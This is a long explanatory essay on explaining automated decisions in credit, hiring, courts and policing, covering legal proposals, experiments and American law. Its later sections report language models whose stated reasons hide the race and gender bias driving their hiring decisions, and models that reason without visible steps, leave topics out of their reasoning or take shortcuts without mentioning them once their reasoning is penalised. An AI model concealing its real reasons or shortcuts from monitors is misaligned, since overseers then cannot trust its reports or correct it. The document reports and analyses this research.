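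Such counterfactuals can miss discrimination if they change only one characteristic at a time. A hiring model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Someone testing the model would therefore have to try every combination of changes, which means three tests for two yes-or-no characteristics, 31 for five, and 1,023 for ten. The method also fails when a model never receives the characteristic. The lender's formula does not include ethnic origin, so the method would not reveal the harm done through the address.

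### Rights to query a system

An institution that picks the counterfactuals can leave out the useful ones. Two of the 2026 proposals would let the refused person choose the counterfactuals. Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. They compare the case worker to a doctor whose patient knows their own life but not which part of it explains a headache.

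In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a more detailed legal right. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, a person could ask for access to a test version of the system that made it. They could change the inputs up to 50 times and see the resulting scores, but not the model's workings. Regulators would define changes that should make no difference, such as a different way of writing a name. If one of these changes shifted the score enough, the person would have grounds for an appeal, and the organisation would have to justify it.

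In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old woman a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer does not have to hire her, but it must explain why the year she graduated matters. This test works where the counterfactuals about protected characteristics failed, because she changes the proxy itself. The lender's applicant could do the same with her address, but someone would still have to rule on whether address is an acceptable feature.

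| Proposal | What a refused person could do | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben and colleagues | Check the data, try corrected values, learn how far equally good models disagree, submit further facts | Training and checking many models; answering submissions |
| Huang and Grote | Query the model a limited number of times with a case worker's help | Paying case workers; leaks of personal data or of the model; gaming by better-off applicants |
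| Stewart | Run up to 50 tests and appeal if the score shifts too much | Storing old versions; systems that behave differently under test; people who can't tell what to test |

A limit on queries protects the system's owner, because someone who can query a model without limit can reconstruct it. The limit protects complex models much better than simple ones. Anyone who knew that the lender used a weighted sum could recover the whole formula from four scores, one for the applicant's own data and one for a change to each feature. It is debatable whether this matters, since a lender with such a simple formula could publish it.

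Stewart expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. The estimate is based on credit records, which Americans can already dispute. About 8 million of the 200 million people with active credit do so each year, or 4%, and each dispute costs about $5 to $10 to handle. The analogy is rough because checking an entry in a record is simpler than running an old model and judging whether its behaviour was justified. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the publicly funded helpers whom Stewart thinks many people would need.

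Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025 to show that such access matters. In the resolved cases, challengers with at least some access to evidence won 101 of 109 (93%), while those without access won one of 11. Good explanations did not seem to help. Among challengers with access, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. The four challengers who received detailed explanations but no access all lost.

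The contrast is much less informative than it looks. As Stewart says, lawyers take cases they can prove, so a strong case may lead to both access and victory. The method also creates part of the contrast. The sample includes published enforcement actions and settlements, which are successes by definition. In doubtful cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which depends partly on how strong their case was. Stewart coded every case alone, and two of the tables disagree about how many challengers without access lost. The cases illustrate how people win once they can check or compare results, but they cannot show how many more would win with a right to query.

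### Choosing among true explanations

Whoever explains a decision can often choose among several explanations, all of which may be true. Even with a formula as simple as the lender's, three standard methods give different explanations of the same refusal. LIME would reproduce the formula's weights, in which missed payments count most. SHAP, which compares the applicant with the average, would show that her address lowered her score most. A counterfactual explanation could mention only income.

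Each answer is accurate because each method measures something different. Income sounds to the applicant like a fair reason for refusing a loan, whereas an address might make her suspect discrimination. A lender that wants few complaints therefore has a reason to choose the method that cites income, and it can do so without lying.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a harsher example. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had an income above $3,000, had been in her job ten years longer and had asked for $100,000 less. It does not mention that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can make decisions seem accountable while the true reasons go unexamined. A company can also make its explanations look fair when its decisions are not.

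An employee can select among explanations without bad intentions. SHAP usually has to estimate its figures from random samples, and Martens and colleagues note that two runs on the same case can name different features as important. An employee who keeps the version that seems clearer may be trying to help. A regulator could limit this freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group before any decisions are made. A right to query would limit it further, because the applicant would decide what to ask.

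### Explanations, trust and appeals

Besides giving the applicant evidence, an explanation may change how she feels about the decision, and so whether she challenges it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports that researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested this with 859 British adults. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

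| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel the process was fair. A sense of being treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations signal that the court takes people's need to understand seriously. People who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing, since both averages are above the midpoint of 4.

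Courts may welcome these results, but fewer appeals are an improvement only if people drop the hopeless ones. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal, whether their ruling was sound or wrong. If explanations reduce that to 40% in both groups, the court hears 90 fewer appeals against sound rulings and 10 fewer against wrong ones. Those 10 people are more trusting but get no remedy. A good explanation would discourage appeals against sound rulings and encourage them against wrong ones. The Dublin experiment measured feelings and intentions about an imaginary case, so it cannot show whether explanations have this effect.

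Earlier research also links explanation to perceived fairness. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. Giving the parties a hearing and making the rulings easier to interpret narrowed the gap. Participants seemed to see human judges as fairer mostly because they believed those judges reach more accurate results and consider cases more thoroughly.

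Getting a favourable decision may matter more to people than getting an explanation. A team including the psychologist Pfeuffer showed 929 people AI decisions about allocating resources, and varied both the outcome and how much the system disclosed. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people trusted the system and found it fair. User satisfaction surveys could therefore make a generous but faulty system look better than a strict and accurate one.

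The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, finds that official evaluations cover efficiency and task performance well but seldom measure fairness, people's understanding or the legitimacy of the procedure. A court could therefore adopt a tool because it saves time without knowing whether the people who lose can understand the result or dispute it effectively.

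### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

An applicant who appeals depends on the official who reviews the decision. Controlled experiments have mostly failed to show that explanations help reviewers find errors.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Only some of them could see the model's formula. Seeing a formula with only two features helped people predict the model's estimates. But people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from an apartment's unusual details.

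In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including questions from a law school admission test. AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Professionals can be misled too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, which should have exposed the bias, their accuracy was still 9.1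 points lower than on their own. The difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Teams did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, probably because they were better at judging when to overrule it. The experiments used older AI systems, and some designs may work despite the average result, but the findings give little support to a policy that relies on explanations to make human review effective.

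Some officials may hardly use the advice. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that such tools have a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This limits both the damage a bad score can do and what a better explanation could achieve. The doctors who could have corrected the hospital score left most of its bias in place, despite having expertise that few loan officers or welfare staff can match.

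Much of this may be because an explanation describes the model's reasoning rather than providing evidence about the person. A loan officer who learns that the address lowered the score by 4 points knows more about the model but nothing new about whether the applicant will repay. The explanation may even make the refusal look more carefully considered. If the officer had the applicant's tenancy agreement, they could see that she has lived there for two years, enter the right figure and approve the loan.

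## Language models in hiring: bias that the stated reasons do not show

A loan officer needs a separate method, such as SHAP, to learn why a scoring model refused someone. A language model is a neural network that generates text, so it can write out its own reasons. When it screens a CV, it can list the candidate's strengths and weaknesses before it answers, and a recruiter can read this reasoning like a colleague's notes. The reasoning may describe the CV accurately but leave out what determined the model's answer.

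### Adding an employer's own words to matched CVs

Researchers test for discrimination in hiring by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In earlier studies that gave such pairs to language models, a simple instruction not to discriminate removed almost all of the difference in how the models treated the two applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked whether the instruction would still work when the prompt contained details that a real employer might include.

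They took 111 CVs of IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. They told the model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, one of which ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. They then measured the gap:

race gap = share of CVs accepted under a Black name − share of the same CVs accepted under a White name

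The researchers tested four open models, which anyone can download. With short prompts, the gap was under two percentage points in all four. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four warnings, the largest gap in any setting was about 12 points.

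Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Meta's page includes language about diversity, but gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted it. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. The experiments do not establish why the gaps ran in this direction, but they show that an employer could forbid any use of race, see the instruction work in a simple test, and then undo its effect by pasting in a paragraph about the company.

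### Reasons that fitted either answer

The race gap in the Meta setting disappeared when the commercial models were asked to give brief reasons before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for mentions of race or gender, using both keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none.

They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a mode its developer had trained to reason at greater length. The model accepted Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White candidates and men. For 63 CVs, the decision changed when the name and pronouns did, but neither ever appeared as a factor in the reasoning.

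One of the CVs belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military and government. When the name on the CV was Tamika Williams, the model's reasoning listed the government background and unpolished format as concerns but described the skills as transferable, and the model recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the reasoning listed the same two concerns and a lack of modern technology experience, and the model recommended rejection. A recruiter who saw only one version would have found a sensible argument based on facts in the CV.

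A single reversal could be chance, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. The evidence for bias is that most of the reversals were in the same direction, which only a comparison across many pairs can show.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's visible reasoning may be more faithful on problems it cannot solve without writing out the steps. Screening a CV does not require written steps, and most CVs contain enough strengths and weaknesses to support either accepting or rejecting the candidate.

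Removing names may not help either. In another test, the researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised CVs. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which historically served Black students, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. College names also indicate prestige and region, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. The next experiment made race a more likely explanation.

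### Finding and removing race and gender inside the model

A language model processes text through dozens of layers. At each layer, it represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. These numbers can serve as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. Interpretability researchers have found that models often encode a concept as a direction in this space. For example, text about women might lie further along one direction than text about men.

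Karvonen and Marks looked for such directions in the four open models. They used artificial paragraphs about decisions such as hiring and lending, in versions that described people of different races and genders. For each layer, they averaged the model's activations over the versions for one group, r₁, and over those for the other group, r₂. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each component by σ, its usual spread, so that naturally large numbers would not dominate:

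direction = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ σ

They then scaled the result to a length of 1 and called it u. Multiplying a set of activations v by u, component by component, and adding up the products gives its position along the direction, written v · u. The neutral position, b, is halfway between the two groups:

b = (r₁ · u + r₂ · u) ÷ 2

When the model later read a real CV, the researchers moved its activations to this neutral position and left everything at right angles to u unchanged:

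new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

They did this for race and gender at every layer and for every word.

A toy model with two activations, which omits the division by σ, illustrates the effect. Suppose the group averages are (4, 7) and (1, 3). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 8 and 3 along u, so the neutral position is their midpoint, 5.5. Now suppose one CV produces (5, 5) under a name from the first group and (2, 1) under a name from the second.

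| | Activations | Position along u | Shift | New activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | (5, 5) | 7 | −1.5 | (4.1, 3.8) |
| Second name | (2, 1) | 2 | +3.5 | (4.1, 3.8) |

After the edit, the rest of the model receives the same numbers under both names, so it processes the two versions identically. In a real model, the two versions would not differ exactly along this direction, so the numbers would match only approximately.

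Even so, the race and gender gaps in the realistic settings usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also greatly reduced the gap between colleges. Because the researchers had found the race direction in artificial paragraphs unrelated to these colleges, this reduction is good evidence that the models had been using the college as a sign of race.

The edit had side effects, which varied by model. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

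| Model | MMLU score before and after | Share of CVs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edit probably made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general, as well as less biased. The model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, but closing a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more of the disfavoured group would raise the average by only 6 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, which seems doubtful for this model. An employer would want to know about any such leniency before using it.

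This experiment is the best evidence in any of these cases that technical understanding of a model can reduce bias. Instructions had failed, and removing names would have left the colleges on the CVs, but changing the model's internals worked across several companies and prompts. The researchers only needed to know where the model encoded race and gender, and did not trace how it weighs a CV. They confirmed that the edit worked by measuring interview rates again.

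The edit also required access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet cannot make it, although the model's developer could. Marks works at one such developer, Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Replications and contrary results in 2026

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases that a model does not mention in its stated reasons. Their method uses a language model to read a sample of CVs and propose features that might affect decisions. It then produces versions of each CV with and without a feature, and counts how often the decision of the model being tested changes. It reports a feature if the change in decisions is statistically significant and the tested model cites the feature in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

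They applied this method to CVs from the 2025 experiments, using seven models that wrote out their reasoning. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, typically by 3 to 5 points, but their written reasoning did not mention it. The method also showed that one model favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not mention languages, a bias nobody had set out to test for.

Models differed in how much they disclosed. On one race-related feature, 6% of GPT-4.1's responses mentioned race, compared with 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. Grok's responses sometimes described demographic details as irrelevant and sometimes cited them in an applicant's favour. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model trained to reason at length was no more open about its biases than a conventionally trained counterpart.

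Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles with Black-sounding and White-sounding names. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large American employers. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

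Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first overshot and then improved. This is plausible, and it means results for 2025 models may not hold for newer ones. But the prompts in this audit gave only basic facts about the job, such as the company's name and location. They did not describe the company's culture or demand exceptional candidates, and those were the details that brought out the gaps in 2025.

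The direction of bias can also depend on the question, so a model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. All five gave the male version a higher salary, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where they could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

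Studies disagree about whether hiding names is enough. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that models favoured women even when told to ignore gender, and that removing the name nearly eliminated the effect. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs and found that languages were still clues to ethnicity and hobbies were still clues to gender. CVs that suggested a Chinese or White man did better than those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias and increased it in some of them. Hiding names probably works when the name is the only clue to gender or ethnicity, which is rare in a real CV.

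Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in language models' activations that tracks how much expertise a model attributes to a person. Pushing a small model's activations along this direction raised the share of candidates hired from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 25%. In several models, a person's race, gender or income shifted their position along the direction, even where the models' answers showed no difference between groups. A model can therefore pass a bias test based on its answers but still have an association that might affect its answers in another setting.

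Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, had less success in removing bias. They found individual neurons linked to race in three open models and reversed the neurons' effect, which changed some biased predictions but left substantial bias. They edited a few neurons in the last layers, whereas Karvonen and Marks shifted whole directions in every layer, and they studied toxic language and medical notes instead of hiring. The two results are compatible, but they suggest that success with one task and one kind of edit may not carry over to others.

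### What matched CVs hold constant

If an edit reduced every gap to zero, the model would treat two people with the same CV alike. That would be worthwhile, but applicants' CVs differ, and the test cannot detect a disadvantage that has already affected what a CV contains.

Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for a job that requires ten unbroken years in the industry. Thirty percent of the men and fifteen percent of the women meet the requirement, partly because more women have taken time off to care for children. The model selects every qualified applicant for an interview and does not use gender.

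| | Applicants | Meet the requirement | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 30% | 240 |
| Women | 200 | 15% | 30 |

A matched-CV test would show no gap, because changing the name on a CV would never change the decision. Yet men are twice as likely as women to get an interview, and women make up 20% of applicants but only 11% of interviewees.

The employer would have to look outside the model to understand these figures. Women may be only a fifth of applicants because of where the company advertises, what it pays or what people have heard about working there. The difference in experience needs a structural explanation, like the one for low spending on Black patients. Previous employers decided who got promotions and training, and a CV records those decisions as the candidate's own achievements.

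Someone also has to decide what the job should require. The employer might find that eight years of experience are enough, or that a career break makes no difference to performance. It could then change the rule and interview more women without asking the model to consider gender. If the job needs ten unbroken years, the employer may have a good reason to keep the rule even though fewer women get interviews.

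Less obvious features require the same judgement. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean that a feature systematically shifts decisions, and leave users to decide whether the shift is legitimate. Speaking Spanish, for example, could be irrelevant to a programmer's job but essential to a nurse's. Some people would even welcome the 2025 gaps, because they favoured groups that human recruiters often disadvantage. But in those experiments the employer had prohibited such a preference, nobody had openly decided on it, and nobody could see it in the stated reasons.

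### How well anyone can explain leading models in late 2026

Language models are used in hiring, and they now also write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers often monitor these models with another AI system that reviews their actions and visible reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

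AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Language models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without visible steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how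 often models omit things in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Developers can accidentally make visible reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, if an employer or regulator punished any mention of race in a screening model's reasons, the model could stop mentioning race with little change in who gets an interview.

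Reading a model's internals could avoid this problem, but no one can yet do so completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

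Researchers can find and change some concepts inside a model, and can sometimes get a useful hint of what it is processing, but they cannot fully explain why a leading model rejected a particular candidate. The model's stated reasons may be correct, but nobody can confirm that by reading them.

### What two impossibility proofs assume

Some of this may improve with better methods, but two theoretical papers identify limits that no method can overcome. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random letters have high complexity because no program much shorter than the letters themselves can print them.

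Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original. If the explanation's program is shorter than the shortest possible program for the original, the two must produce different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would itself be a program for the original and shorter than the shortest possible one, which is a contradiction. This formalizes Rudin's point that a simple copy of a black box must be wrong for some inputs.

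Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. But Rao's theorem does not establish where the errors occur or how much they matter. A simplified account of a hiring model might be wrong about one CV in a billion, or about every candidate who went to Morehouse. Testing can tell these cases apart. Rao also shows that an explanation covering only a limited range of inputs can be much simpler and remain accurate within that range.

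Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, include the quality of the model as well. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- the task is complex, meaning that the right outputs have high complexity even for someone who knows the inputs;
- the model performs well, meaning that it gives high probability to the right outputs;
- people can understand the explanation, which requires at least that it be short;
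- the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that one could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities for any input, as precisely as one liked.

Leaving out small terms, the result is

model's average surprise at the right output + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output

Surprise is low when the model gives the right output a high probability. Suppose a model generates images, and the right image takes an average of 1,000,000 bits to specify. If the model's average surprise is 200,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 800,000 bits, or about 100,000 characters of text. A better model would have lower surprise, so its explanation would have to be longer.

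The theorem is much weaker for decisions such as hiring. An output's complexity cannot be much greater than its length, and "yes" or "no" takes a single bit. The right-hand side of the inequality is then close to zero, so the theorem does not rule out a short and complete explanation of a system that only accepts or rejects people, such as the one that exists for the lender's formula. A language model that also writes a page about each candidate has more complex outputs, but that complexity depends on the text it produces, not on how important the decision is.

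Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Neither proof counts against partial explanations. Karvonen and Marks found a race direction that explains almost nothing about how a model writes poetry or judges programming experience, yet it was accurate enough to remove most of the bias. The proofs also don't undermine the European right to an explanation, which entitles a person to an intelligible account of how a system used their data, not to a way to predict everything the system might do. They do rule out a policy of accepting a leading model only if someone can supply a short and perfect description of it.

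### Police officers and plausible self-explanations

An incomplete explanation can be useful if readers know it is incomplete, but a language model's reasons usually look complete. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines what this could mean for policing, where British forces are considering using language models to draft reports, sort incoming calls and summarise intelligence.

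They start from the premise that rules for police AI developed around tools that each did one job. A tool that estimates the risk of reoffending produces a score. People can compare its errors across groups, and methods such as SHAP can show which inputs influenced it. Officers can then weigh the score against information the tool does not have. A language model might instead write a page explaining why someone poses a risk. An officer cannot tell whether the page gives the actual basis for the assessment or only the most plausible argument for it.

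Human review is harder too. To check whether a summary of a long case file has left out something important, an officer has to read the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. If the officer relies on the summary, the review adds little. Relins and Birks also warn that uses that sound harmless can become serious. A summary of an incident report may seem like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later use it to decide whether a child needs protection.

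Their paper draws on earlier research and contains no new experiment with police officers. Evidence from hiring supports their concern about review. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

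Relins and Birks call for a pause on the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers can evaluate them for specific police tasks. They also want an independent body with regulatory authority, and they prefer single-purpose tools wherever practical. They recognise that this last recommendation has limits. PredPol was a single-purpose tool with a published formula, but its forecasts could still repeat the gaps in police records.

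They may also be too pessimistic about measuring bias in free text. Keita and colleagues counted the adjectives in recommendations for men and women, and the CV experiments reduced long passages of reasoning to interview rates. Similarly, before using a model to summarise incidents, a police force could prepare pairs of reports that differ only in the names and ethnic backgrounds of the people involved. It could have the model summarise them, then ask supervisors who see only one version of each which cases they would escalate. This would test whether the summaries lead officers to treat similar people differently, though it would not reveal how the model works or catch every omission.

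## American laws on credit, hiring and insurance: reasons, audits and liability

Researchers found the race gaps in the CV experiments by counting interviews, after the models' written reasons had shown no sign of them. American law uses both methods. Some statutes require an organisation to give its reasons to an individual, and others require it to measure results across groups. Discrimination law can also require an employer to drop a practice that excludes one group.

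| Law | What an organisation must do | What a large gap between groups leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (federal), duty to give reasons | Tell a refused applicant the main reasons | Nothing under this duty |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Have a hiring tool audited every year and publish the figures | Nothing under this law |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado, from January 2027) | Describe the system's role in an unfavourable decision; offer correction and human review | Nothing new, though existing discrimination law still applies |
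| SB 21-169 (Colorado, insurers only) | Check whether outside data and models discriminate unfairly | The insurer must correct the gap if it counts as unfair |
| Disparate-impact law (federal and state) | Justify a practice that disadvantages a group | A court can order the employer to change the practice |

### Reason codes in credit refusals

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, marital status and certain other characteristics. Its rules, known as Regulation B, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons. These must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include all the main ones. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, the rules suggest that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

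Lenders usually pick the reasons from a list of standard phrases, such as "length of employment" or "limited credit experience", each with its own code. One method the official notes suggest is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The applicant who scored 7 when she needed 8 fell below average only on address history and income, so her letter would cite length of residence and income. SHAP, introduced decades later, does the same subtraction for a weighted sum.

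The lender doesn't have to tell her in the letter how many points she lost on each factor, or what would have been enough for approval. She would learn less from it than from the counterfactual that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. The lender also doesn't have to explain why it is fair to count length of residence, which the sample form in Regulation B lists as a possible reason.

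One purpose of the letters is to help people find mistakes in their credit files, and such mistakes are common. In a study published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About 21% got an error corrected, 13% saw their credit score change, and 5% saw it improve enough that they might have qualified for a cheaper loan. These people had help and were not responding to a refusal, so the study shows what checking can achieve but not how often a letter leads someone to check. Critics say the letters rarely tell people anything they can act on.

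For nearly fifty years, lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, but this has not closed the gaps between groups. In 2023 lenders refused about 17% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages and about 6% of White applicants. Anyone can calculate these rates because federal rules require many mortgage lenders to record applicants' race, which Regulation B generally forbids for other consumer credit.

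*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) found that credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the racial gap in mortgage approvals, which suggests that most of the gap does not come from lenders treating similar people differently. A difference of one or two percentage points remained, and risks missing from the data explained at least some of that. Automated underwriting systems that did not use race also approved minority applicants less often. The typical refused applicant therefore probably received a true reason, such as a low credit score. But that reason does not address the differences in wealth and credit history behind the score, which are outside the lender's system.

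The duty has had more influence on how lenders build their models. An officer of one lender said it forces developers to ask whether they are comfortable telling the world what they rely on. *Five policy uses* reports that the duty has made lenders cautious about complex models and created a market for tools designed to comply with it. This is an achievement for explainability, though nobody seems to have measured how many unfair features the duty has kept out of lenders' models.

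The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation B, said in guidance issued in May 2022 that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by pointing to the complexity of its technology. The bureau also warned that explanations based on an approximate copy of a model might not be accurate enough, which is close to Rudin's objection. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The statute and Regulation B still require accurate reasons, so a refused applicant can argue in court that a lender's stated reasons were not the real ones.

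### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, takes the other approach. An employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor doesn't have to know how the tool works, because the main figure needs only its results:

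impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so it can detect a tool that disadvantages only Black women.

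Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination, so 0.67 would raise a concern. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes 0.67 and notifies its candidates has complied and can keep using the tool.

Few employers have published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule the other factors. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters weigh the score alongside other evidence, and then publish nothing. Outsiders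 cannot distinguish that employer from one that has no tool or one that is ignoring the law.

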